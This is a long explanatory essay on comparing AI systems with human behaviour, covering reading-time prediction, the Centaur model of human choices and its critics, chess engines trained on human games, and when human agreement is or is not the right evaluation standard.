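The models in these comparisons differ in size, design and training data as well as accuracy, so it is hard to tell why some are more human-like. Chang Ortega and colleagues kept size, design and training data the same and varied only the training objective. One network learned only to name the object in a picture, which is the usual way to train an accurate classifier. Another learned only which pictures are likely to occur. Nine more learned both, in different proportions.

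The researchers compared the networks with people on six benchmarks, and a mixture of objectives did best on every one. The best share for the second objective was close to 0.5 on four of them. It was about 0.3 on the benchmark for whether a network relies on the same parts of a picture as people do, and about 0.8 on the one that measures how people's answers spread when a picture is ambiguous.

One of these benchmarks concerns how glossy a surface looks. An earlier study had found that a network trained without labels predicted people's judgments better than a classifier did, but the two networks also had different designs. When the networks had the same design, the classifier did better than the one trained without labels, and a network trained with an equal mixture of both methods did better than either.

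Nine of the eleven networks were mixtures, so if the winner on each benchmark were random, a mixture would win all six about 30% of the time ($(9/11)^6 = 0.30$). The gradual rise and fall of the scores on some benchmarks is better evidence than the number of wins. The result for shape and texture fits this pattern less well. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, networks trained with a larger share of the second objective relied more on shape, as people do. The network trained only on the second objective is not a fair comparison there, because it never learned to name objects. With these reservations, the study suggests that networks trained only for correct labels agree with people somewhat less than they could. The mixtures' errors were still less human-like than those of large image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which learned from far more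 data.

### Reading times

The most basic kind of accuracy for a language model is how well it predicts the next word. Psychologists compare these predictions with eye-tracking records, because people look longer at words they don't expect. The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the word, so unlikely words have a high surprisal. If people slow down at those words, the model's predictions resemble their expectations.

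At first, language models that predicted words more accurately also fitted human reading times better. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, cite a 2018 study in which this relationship was linear. The trend later reversed. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler examined the Pythia series of models at different points in training and found that the fit improved until the models had read about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words), then got steadily worse as training continued to 300 billion.

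Larger models also predict human reading times less accurately than smaller ones from the same family. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) still lists this among the main findings in the field. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found a similar pattern with brain scans.

One explanation is that large models are trained on far more text than a person reads. Someone reading about a voyage may pause at the word "sextant", but a model trained on thousands of sea stories assigns the word a fairly high probability, so its surprisal underestimates the pause. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), which studies the reading of Chinese, reports that larger models underestimate the time people spend on names but overestimate it for function words such as "of" and "the".

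Michaelov and Levy propose instead that reading speed depends mostly on simple statistics, such as how often a word occurs and how often it follows the word before it. They argue that readers usually move on from a word in under a quarter of a second, before the brain has fully processed the context. They tested this using eye-tracking records from 470 people who read 55 short passages, and counts of words and word sequences from six large text collections. The frequencies of single words and pairs predicted reading times best, and sequences of three, four and five words did progressively worse. The Pythia models' predictions fit reading times best at about the point in training when they were most like these simple counts. This is a correlation, and it's compatible with the first explanation, since a model that relies on simple counts would also give "sextant" a low probability.

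Giving a model one human limitation does not guarantee more human-like behaviour. Large models may fit badly because they remember too much, and Michaelov and Levy cite several studies in which shortening the context or limiting the memory improved the fit. But *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that a memory that fades like a person's made models learn language better and predict reading times worse.

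### Predicting people's choices

Surprisal measures how improbable a word is according to a model. A strong model's surprisal can be a poor match for what readers find unexpected, but the model may still be good at predicting what people do, much as a teacher who finds a sum easy may know where pupils will go wrong. Psych-201, which contains records of psychology experiments, tests this ability to predict behaviour.

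On this test, more capable base models were more human-like. Binz and colleagues found that the base models in Alibaba's Qwen family got better at predicting people with each generation. Post-training made models worse at predicting people. This held for three model families, nearly every pair of a base model and its post-trained version, and every kind of post-training the researchers examined.

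The loss, measured as Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores), averaged 0.11 for training to follow instructions, 0.14 for training to reason and 0.07 for training to process images. These effects are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen score from the post-trained model is worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

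The loss from instruction training has grown over time, from 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These figures only measure how far each assistant falls short of its own base model. Because the base models improved over the same period, the newest Qwen assistants aren't necessarily less human-like than older ones.

The post-trained models' top predictions also matched people's responses less often, so overconfidence is not the only cause of the loss. The loss was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers removes human shortcuts and biases that base models had picked up from text. Predictions also got worse when the researchers used the chat format in which people normally talk to these models. The main results leave out this format, so they may understate the problem for ordinary chatbots.

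### Describing the person

Many researchers try to make a model more human-like by giving it a persona, a description of the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues tested this by putting a short interview before each transcript, with details such as the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The interview made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. Including the participant's age did not help even in experiments on development, where behaviour is known to change with age.

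One likely reason is that the transcript already contains the person's earlier responses. After someone has turned down ten gambles in a row, knowing that she is 35 and has a degree hardly helps to predict her eleventh choice. Personas might help more when a model has no earlier responses. They may also improve the average answer of a simulated group without helping to predict individuals. This would explain why demographic details helped most models when Liu and colleagues repeated published experiments.

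### When people follow the textbook

Post-training can also improve predictions, depending on the task. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, such as haggling over a price or deciding whether to trust a seller. The researchers also tested single-round games and choices between two lotteries. For each pair, they recorded which model's predictions correlated better with what people did.

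| Decisions to predict | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| All games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Games with one round | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues explain the reversal by how closely people's play matches what theory says is rational. In one-round games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Post-trained models' predictions were also closer to the equilibrium than base models' predictions (0.41 against 0.28). Once people have a history with an opponent, they reward, retaliate and bluff, and post-trained models predict this less well than base models do.

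Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's correlation with people's bargaining decisions was typically 0.36 higher than its post-trained version's. Among those with fewer than 3 billion, it was 0.22 higher. In repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, the base models' advantage was only 0.04 to 0.11. Participants in the multi-round games played only against language models, though most did not know this, so the results may not carry over exactly to games between people.

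### When feedback made a model more human-like

An earlier result seems to contradict Psych-201. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3: the original, one trained to follow instructions, and one also trained on human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and it learns to produce the kind they prefer. The third version was the most human-like on three language tasks, including in its mistakes.

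*LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2025) describes one of the tasks in detail. The model continues a phrase such as "The dog with the cats" with either "is" or "are". People sometimes choose "are" because the nearest noun is plural. The original GPT-3 got 97% of such phrases right, while the version trained with human feedback got only 28% right, which is below chance. Across nine kinds of phrase, the correlation between the model's accuracy and people's rose from −0.04 to 0.86, so the model became more human-like on this task partly by becoming less accurate.

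The two findings are based on different measures. A correlation does not measure overall accuracy, so a model that made the same mistake as people but far more often could still score well, whereas the measure in Psych-201 would penalise it.

The tasks also suit different models. The GPT-3 experiment gave the models instructions but no examples, and the original GPT-3 had trouble with some phrases even when both nouns were singular. Some of the improvement may therefore come from understanding the instructions better. A Psych-201 transcript contains many of the person's responses, which a base model can continue.

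Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues suggest that the people who ranked the answers may have preferred some with agreement errors without noticing. Post-training has changed since GPT-3, and many newer models also get rewards for correct answers, which would discourage such errors. The phrase experiment compared only two models, and its results were reported as preliminary, so Psych-201 is much stronger evidence about post-training in general. But the GPT-3 result, like the one-round games, is a reason not to assume that post-training always makes a model less human-like.

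### Less varied answers

A model could also give plausible answers every time and still fail to reproduce the differences between people. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested ten open models for this in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*. In one task, people had chosen which of 88 colours best went with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each person did this twice for every word, so the researchers could separate one person's indecision from disagreement between people. The other task used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin to estimate how many different concepts of an animal or a politician exist in a population.

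In the colour task, none of the models varied as much as people did. In the other task, only a few did, and none of these had been trained on human or AI preferences. Models with such training usually varied no more than their counterparts without it, although Google's Gemma models did under some settings.

Murthy and colleagues tried to create simulated individuals by giving the models personas or by making their choice of words more random. Putting unrelated, shuffled text before the question increased the variety of answers more than either method. This is a poor way to simulate a population, since the differences between people don't come from whatever random text they have just read. A company that interviews a hundred simulated customers may in effect be interviewing the same few customers repeatedly.

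### Chess programs that learn from people

Stronger versions of the chess engine Stockfish tended to predict human moves better than weaker ones, but Maia, which learned from human games, predicted them better than any of the Stockfish versions. Maia's successors have continued to improve.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, the latest version of Maia, and compared it with the original Maia, with Maia-2 and with Allie, a program that learns from records of games much as a language model learns from text. The test used 884,049 positions from fast online games, excluding opening moves and positions where a player was short of time.

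| Program | Parameters | Uses earlier moves | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 92 million | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | Yes | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | Yes | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | Yes | 57.1% |

Within the Maia-3 family, larger models predicted human moves better, the opposite of the pattern for reading times. Some of the improvement since Maia-2 probably comes from giving the model a player's earlier moves, which reveal plans and weaknesses. *Matilda* (2026), a June paper on another chess program, still called Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves.

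The design behind Maia-3 also makes engines stronger. When Monroe and colleagues built it into Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine, Leela gained more than 100 rating points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%. Leela learned from games against itself, while Maia-3 learned from games between people. The same design improvement therefore made play stronger or more human, depending on which moves the network had to predict.

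A single network can predict the moves of players of different strengths. *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains that Maia-2 receives the position along with each player's rating, which is sorted into one of 11 bands. By changing only the rating, a user can have the same program predict a beginner's move or an expert's, so the knowledge needed for good moves doesn't prevent it from predicting bad ones.

No program could get close to 100%, so a score of 57.1% is better than it may sound. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. Nobody knows exactly where the limit is, so it's unclear how much programs can still improve. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) adds that the share of matching moves doesn't capture this variation.

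Chess is better suited than most tasks to training models on human behaviour, because websites record millions of human games and everyone plays by the same rules. Such training can work elsewhere too. Centaur, a language model further trained on people's responses in psychology experiments, got better at predicting what people would do, even in experiments it was not trained on.

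## What agreement shows about how a system works

Centaur predicts people's choices well. Whether it follows that Centaur reaches those choices in the same way people do depends on what "the same way" means. In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and what steps it takes, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

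Suppose a shop assistant and a till both add 27 and 48. They match at the computational level because they solve the same problem. Their hardware differs, and so do their algorithms, because the assistant adds the units, carries a ten and then adds the tens, while the till adds binary numbers. Mistakes and delays reveal more about these differences than correct totals, which reveal nothing about them. The assistant is slower when there is a ten to carry, and sometimes forgets it and gets 65. But a programmer could make the till pause and drop a ten just as often while still adding in binary.

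In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and produces the next line. The machine could pass for a person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, since its programmers had worked out all the answers beforehand. Even when a system's behaviour matches a person's perfectly, the processes that produce it may therefore differ.

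Nobody could build a machine that works from a complete list of possible histories. Even a game in which a player picks one of two levers each round and either wins or loses has $4^{150}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible histories after 150 rounds. A real system that copes with new histories must rely on regularities instead. These may differ from the regularities people rely on, and much of the dispute about Centaur is over which ones it uses.

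### How Centaur learned to predict people

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur from Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B. They trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They had written out each session as text, with the instructions, what the participant saw and what they chose. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. The training loss counted only errors in predicting the human responses.

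They held out a tenth of the participants and some entire experiments for testing. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of people's responses, where lower is better. Cognitive scientists designed the specialised models for particular kinds of task.

| Test | What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psych-101 experiments | The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
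| Two-step task with magic carpets | The story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Game with three options | The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | The subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur gave a typical response a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The comparison somewhat favoured Centaur, because each specialised model used one set of parameter values for everybody, while Centaur could adjust its predictions to each person's habits, using the transcript. In the three-option game, the specialised model used parameters from a two-option game and did little better than guessing, which would score 1.10.

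Centaur can also play a game by itself, with its own choices fed back into the transcript. In one game with two options, it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to the 52.8 people earned, and explored the less familiar option about as much as people did. In another test, it predicted 64% of people's choices in economic games but only 35% of an artificial player's.

In a preprint, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) called their model, Centaur, "the first foundation model of human cognition". In the published article, they more modestly call it "a foundation model" and leave turning it into a unified theory to future research. The title of Helmholtz Munich's press release, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, makes a claim about process that the prediction scores alone can't support.

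### Behaviour without cognition

*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind, towards a model of "behavior sans cognition". A theory of cognition proposes mechanisms that rule out some kinds of behaviour. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows people to recall an event more easily the longer ago it happened. Centaur could probably learn to predict even that, given suitable data. If its predictions were poor, nobody would know whether to blame the data, the training method or the network's design, so the failure would not refute any particular idea about the mind.

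Centaur predicts the artificial player poorly, which shows that it learned something specific to people. But the same training on the artificial player's choices might have produced an equally good model of that player, so the result doesn't answer this objection. Orr and colleagues also doubt that Centaur is general in the relevant sense, because it performs the same task in every experiment, predicting the next piece of text. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) also rejects Centaur's generality.

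The objection is more convincing against Centaur as a theory than against the possibility that it shares some mechanisms with people. A trained network can contain mechanisms that nobody has described, and Binz and colleagues suggest looking for them in Centaur.

The evidence from Centaur's internal states is weak so far. Binz and colleagues predicted the brain activity of people doing the two-step task more accurately from Centaur's internal states than from Llama's. For people reading sentences, the correlation was only 0.007 higher with Centaur. Orr and colleagues point out that the method fits a separate formula for each person and brain region. They also argue that anything that performs a task, brain or network, must carry information about that task. If so, the match would be evidence about Marr's computational level but not about the algorithm.

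Other critics looked for behaviour that a human mind could not produce. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, report that simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, made Centaur behave in wildly implausible ways. O'Grady (2025), in a news report for *Science*, described critics' examples, including recall of far too many digits and superhuman reaction times. People can usually repeat about seven digits because of how their memory works. A system without that limit probably remembers differently, so this disagreement is better evidence about the process than many agreements would be.

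### Predictions without the instructions

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur could still predict people's choices better than the specialised models when the text described no task. A participant who hasn't read the instructions doesn't know what to do, but Centaur relied on the earlier choices. On some other tasks, it did worse than the specialised models once those choices were removed.

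If someone in a two-key experiment repeats the previous choice 80% of the time, a model that includes only this habit, and no information about what the keys do, would have an average negative log-likelihood of 0.50 per choice, compared with 0.69 for random guessing (lower is better).

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best in three ways. The first version removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened on each trial, the second replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J", and the third kept only the choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks in the first two versions, and on two of the four in the third.

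Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. Its results on the version with only the choices are good evidence that it can exploit patterns in the sequence of choices. However, Centaur predicted choices better with the original text in every comparison, so the rest of the text also helped.

The order to answer "J" is a less convincing test, because the people in the transcripts had never received it. Someone reading such a transcript would soon notice that the participant was ignoring the order and stop expecting "J" every time. Centaur's task is to predict the participant, so ignoring the order may be the right response. A fairer experiment would also give the new instruction to new participants and check whether Centaur's predictions changed along with their behaviour.

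People do repeat their choices, so it is reasonable for a model to use their habits to predict what they will do. This becomes a problem when the aim is to learn how behaviour adapts. If a lever that used to give good rewards stops giving them, a model that has learned only that a person repeats choices will predict that the person keeps pulling it, but the person may switch.

### Matching Centaur without its training

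In the two-step task, a player picks one of two spaceships, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other 30%. The player then picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure with a chance that drifts slowly. Suppose a ship goes to its less usual planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats successful choices will take the same ship again, while one who considers where each ship usually goes will take the other, because it is more likely to reach that planet. People and Centaur both mix the two strategies.

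Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested whether Centaur's special training was necessary. They gave five general-purpose language models a document about the task's rewards to consult, and estimated how well each model predicted 300 human decisions. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58. Centaur's published score on the magic-carpet version was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the specialised model and 0.63 for Llama.

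This is close to Centaur's result, but four of the five models were significantly worse than Centaur in an approximate statistical test. Da Pelo and colleagues also had to estimate probabilities by asking for each answer 150 times, whereas Binz and colleagues read them directly from the network. More seriously, when Da Pelo's team removed information about the current trial's reward from the document, the scores of two models worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, almost the same as guessing. People learn the current reward only after choosing, so the original document seems to have given the models information that the participants lacked. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary models can match Centaur under the same conditions.

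Da Pelo and colleagues also rated Centaur's resemblance to people from 0 to 1 in three respects. It scored 0.96 for performance on the two-step task, about 0.37 for the range of human abilities it covers, and 0.17 for structure. The structural score asks whether the system has the parts that theories of human learning propose. Centaur can retain information between a choice and its outcome, but it lacks the human limit on memory and, according to Da Pelo and colleagues, does not learn from each outcome or calculate where a ship is likely to go. With structure counting for half, the total is

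$$0.5 \times 0.17 + 0.25 \times 0.37 + 0.25 \times 0.96 = 0.42.$$

The separate scores are more informative than the total, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.51 when Da Pelo and colleagues changed how the scores were weighted. The structural score is also open to dispute. They say that Centaur does not learn during the task because its parameters are fixed, but its internal states change as the transcript grows, and these changes could have a similar effect. They also found no explicit calculation of the ship's destination in Centaur's design, but a network can learn a calculation that its designers never built in. Settling either question would require experiments on the network itself.

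### Answers from later work

Binz and colleagues, who made Centaur, have since provided better evidence that it does more than memorise its training experiments. In the Psych-201 study, they tested it on experiments that were not in its training data. Its predictions improved on those of the model it came from by an average $d$ of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from Centaur would be better than one from the original model about 58% of the time. The gain is modest, but larger than the average loss of 0.11 from instruction training. The result doesn't rule out a general shortcut, such as repeating the last choice, which could also help with predictions in new experiments.

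Researchers can use Centaur to build a theory, which is one response to the complaint that it doesn't offer one. Binz and colleagues tried this using an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule that combines the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability is easy to understand and fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

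Here Centaur only has to show which choices are predictable, and it could do that even if it worked nothing like a person. But it may not be needed for this purpose. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that the GeCCo method has a language model write readable theories as short programs, and that these programs matched or exceeded Centaur's predictions without further training of the language model.

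### When agreement is the training target

Da Pelo and colleagues argue that Centaur's close fit to human choices is unsurprising, because its training rewarded exactly that. How much agreement reveals about the process depends on how likely a system with a different process would be to agree just as well. If $p$ is the probability of a human-like process before the test, $a$ the chance that such a process would produce the observed agreement, and $b$ the chance that a different process would, then the probability after the test is

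$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

Suppose that a system has a 10% chance of using the same process as people ($p$), and that systems using that process agree with people 90% of the time ($a$). If systems with other processes agree 10% of the time ($b$), a match raises the probability that the system uses the human process to 50%, but if training on human choices raises $b$ to 80%, a match raises it only to 11%.

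Training can improve an agreement score while making it worse evidence of understanding. If a model can predict most choices from a person's habits, training that rewards only correct predictions does little to make it use the instructions. Its score still rises, and a reader may mistake the improvement for evidence that it has learned how people understand the task. Human-like choices from ERMI, the learner trained on realistic problems, are better evidence of the process behind them than equally human-like choices from Centaur would be, because ERMI was not trained on the human choices it was tested on.

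Developers can also build the solution into a system themselves. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes how programmers can work out the abstract form of the problems in a human intelligence test and program the solution, as Thomas Evans did for analogy problems in the 1960s. The test then measures the programmer's understanding, much as Block's imaginary machine displays the intelligence of the people who filled its memory.

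### The case against human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, object to using human tests on AI. Psychologists develop a test for a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and check that the answers reflect the trait they want to measure. A language model does not belong to that population. Sühr and colleagues compare giving it such a test to putting a heart monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead.

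For a personality questionnaire, they write the answer to question $i$ as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\xi + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\xi$ is the person's level of a trait such as extraversion, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the answer depends on it, $\alpha_i$ is a constant for that question, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Scores from two groups are comparable only if people with the same level of the trait tend to give the same answers in both groups. This property is called measurement invariance.

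A model can get a human-looking score without answering the way people do. For example, a questionnaire might ask people to rate their agreement with "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" from 1 to 5. The second statement is scored in reverse, so an answer of 4 counts as 2. A model that answers 4 to both gets an average of 3, which looks ordinary: in one large human sample, the averages for five personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. But the model has agreed with two opposite statements, while people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. Earlier research by Sühr and others found a similar tendency to agree with opposite statements in models trained to follow instructions.

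Sühr and colleagues would prefer tests of traits that distinguish AI systems from one another, and people may not have those traits. They acknowledge that such tests also need a population, and it's unclear what that population would be. Researchers sometimes treat a model as one individual and sometimes as a whole population, and new models replace old ones before anyone can study a representative sample.

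### What human tests can still show

The objection mainly concerns hidden traits. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing people's and models' performance on the same test can be informative. A researcher can avoid most of the problem by limiting the claim to behaviour. Saying that a model chooses the same answers as a group of people on a set of questions doesn't require the model to have a personality, and a designer who only wants to know how travellers will read a sign may need nothing more. But the claim covers only situations like those in the test. Agreement in normal conditions does little to help the designer predict what travellers will do in a smoke-filled terminal, unless the reasons for the agreement still apply there.

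Controlled variations, like adding a holiday to patients' messages, can test what agreement shows about how a system works, if people also respond to the altered versions. Orr and colleagues note that nobody had tested people on the text versions of the experiments that Centaur reads, so a difference between Centaur and people could come from the format rather than from cognition.

Alex Taylor and colleagues proposed a related method in 2022 for comparing the minds of people, animals and machines. Like Block, they start from the problem that many processes can produce the same behaviour. In their "signature testing", researchers look for the errors, biases and limits that a particular process would produce, instead of asking whether an animal or machine solves a problem. In the addition example, slowness when carrying a ten is a signature of the assistant's method. Biases and limits are usually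 more informative than capacities, because any good method produces the right total.

A single signature can still have several causes, so a combination of signatures is more convincing. If a system with a different process had a 30% chance of showing each of five signatures, and the chances were independent, it would show all five only about 0.2% of the time. But the chances are not independent if the system has learned from records of people who showed all five, so the test works best with patterns that were absent from the training data, or with changes to the task that should produce a new pattern.

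Lacking the human signatures would not show that a model is incompetent. A till, for example, adds correctly even though it doesn't carry tens as a shop assistant does. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Rathkopf and Millière call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to dismiss a strategy merely because people don't use it.

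## When human behaviour is the wrong standard

Whether agreement with people counts as success depends on what the system is for. A till that occasionally failed to carry a ten would behave more like a shop assistant, but it would be worse at adding up prices. A simulated shop assistant that made the same mistake could be useful to a company that trains supervisors to spot errors.

### Copying mistakes

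Suppose a medicine label reads "take two tablets twice a day", and some patients take two tablets a day instead of four. A pharmacist studying which labels confuse people needs simulated patients who make this mistake about as often as real ones do. But software that fills a pill box has to put in four tablets for each day, no matter how many patients would put in two.

Ying and colleagues recommend human answers as the standard for tests of human-like thinking, but they make an exception for tasks such as proving theorems, writing programs and predicting protein structures. These tasks have a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on what people do, and copying people's errors could be counterproductive.

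When most people give the same wrong answer to a question, a system can't both agree with them and be correct. If this happens on 10% of the questions in a test, and most people answer the rest correctly, a system that scores 100% on either accuracy or agreement with the majority scores 90% on the other. No system can score above 95% on both.

Some human errors come from shortcuts that save time and memory, but a system with enough of both would gain nothing by making the same errors.

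An AI tutor is a harder case, because it has to predict which mistakes a pupil is likely to make without making them itself. It can do both if it gives its own answer separately from its prediction of the pupil's answer. An evaluation would then need to score the answer for correctness and the prediction for agreement with pupils. Post-training, which makes language models slightly worse at predicting people, could raise the correctness score and lower the agreement score.

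### Problems nobody has solved

Agreement with human behaviour can measure success only on tasks that people can do. It could not be used to assess an AI system's proof of a theorem that mathematicians have tried and failed to prove for decades.

Before the proof, nobody knew whether the theorem was true, so a system would have scored a higher match rate by failing as everyone else had. Error consistency would not help either. If people solve none of the problems in a set and a system solves a share $p$ of them, they agree only on the problems the system fails, so $c_{obs} = 1-p$. The agreement expected by chance is also $1-p$, so the score is 0 whether the system solves one problem or all of them.

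The correctness of an AI system's proof depends on its logic, not on how closely the system resembles people. Human behaviour could still be a useful standard for how the system explains the proof, since mathematicians who want to build on the result need to follow the explanation.

### Questions without an agreed answer

Ying and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to score a system against a single fixed label on questions about humour, social appropriateness or what is morally permissible. They argue that evaluators must instead compare its answers with the whole range of human answers.

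The case for using human reactions as the standard is most convincing for humour. If a joke makes nobody laugh, it's hard to see what else could make it funny, so a record of an audience's reactions almost settles whether the joke is funny, at least to that audience.

Moral questions are different because a majority can be wrong. Suppose 70% of people would keep the money if a cashier gave them too much change. A shop could use this figure to estimate its losses, but the figure doesn't show that keeping the money is acceptable, and many who would keep it may agree that it isn't. Asking people what is right, instead of what they would do, avoids counting behaviour that people themselves think is wrong. But the answers still describe opinion, and a model that matched them would have to change its answers whenever opinion changed, even if nobody had offered a new argument.

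Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, call agreement with people a weak substitute for a correct answer. People's answers are uncertain, and a model could reason well without reproducing them.

A defender of human data could reply that every alternative also comes from people. A company's rulebook or a philosopher's theory is the opinion of a much smaller group, and a broad sample at least prevents the developer from choosing the answers. This is a good reason to prefer a survey to the benchmark author's private judgment, but it does not make the majority right. More modestly, accurate survey data on how people disagree can help a chatbot describe the disagreement fairly instead of presenting one side as obvious.

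### Knowing when to rely on a system

Another argument for human-like behaviour holds even when people are wrong. People have a lifetime of practice at judging what other people can do, and they may judge machines the same way. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024) describes an early test of this idea by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan. They showed participants a question and whether a person or a language model had answered it correctly, then asked whether the same person or model would get a related question right. They collected nearly 19,000 predictions across 79 tasks.

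Participants were fairly good at predicting other people and much worse at predicting models. For example, someone who sees a model invert a matrix may assume it can also do simple arithmetic, which is a safe assumption about a person but was not always safe for the models of the time. More capable models, such as GPT-4, also tended to do worse than smaller ones when the stakes were high.

In a made-up example, a user has 100 tasks and gives a model only those she expects it to do correctly.

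| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model can do | 85 | 60 |
| Tasks the user gives it | 90 | 50 |
| Correct results | 80 | 49 |
| Mistakes | 10 | 1 |

Each correct result saves her an hour. If she loses an hour to each mistake, Model A saves her 70 hours overall and Model B saves 48. If she loses ten hours to each mistake, Model A loses her 20 hours overall and Model B saves 39. Model A can do more of the tasks, but she can't tell which ones it will get wrong.

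The models in the 2024 study are long out of date, and Rambachan suggested that people might get better at predicting models as they gained experience with them. Newer models make fewer mistakes on most tasks, but the remaining mistakes may still surprise people. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the kinds of question that people found easier tended to be harder for models, although nobody in that study had to predict which questions a model would get right.

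If a model failed on the same questions as people, users' existing habits would serve them well. But a developer could also make a system predictable by limiting it to tasks it does reliably, having it warn users when it is likely to be wrong, or teaching users where it fails.

### Sounding human

Users may want a system whose mistakes they can foresee without wanting one that talks like a person. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured how human a piece of text sounds by using GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate whether the text is more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said". For a text $s$, the score is

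$$T(s) = \log\frac{P(\text{he said } s)+P(\text{she said } s)}{P(\text{it said } s)}.$$

On one measure of how human-like a text is, "Hello!" gets a positive score and a line of computer code gets a negative one. Researchers applied this measure to more than 400,000 examples, including several collections in which people had chosen between two answers to the same prompt. They concluded that users prefer less human-like answers in many contexts.

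A smaller user study suggested why. Pleasantries such as "happy to help" made answers longer and less informative, and some people found phrases such as "I can imagine that feeling" misleading coming from a machine. So users may object to padding and pretence more than to human-like language in general. A user's choice between two answers also doesn't show which one would have served them better.

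Cheng and colleagues found that human-sounding answers also tended to sound warm and socially close, qualities that other researchers have linked to emotional dependence and excessive trust. These findings are a reason for concern, but they are not evidence that a friendly tone causes dependence or excessive trust.

The MIT result makes this concern more serious. If people already expect models to have human patterns of expertise, a human tone could strengthen that expectation. People may be more likely to overtrust a chatbot that talks like a doctor but makes mistakes no doctor would make than one that sounds like a machine. Neither study tested this combination, but if the worry is right, developers should avoid making a system sound more human than its pattern of mistakes justifies.

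### The careful and competent driver

One compromise is to take people as the standard, but only when they behave well. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does this for self-driving vehicles. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall.

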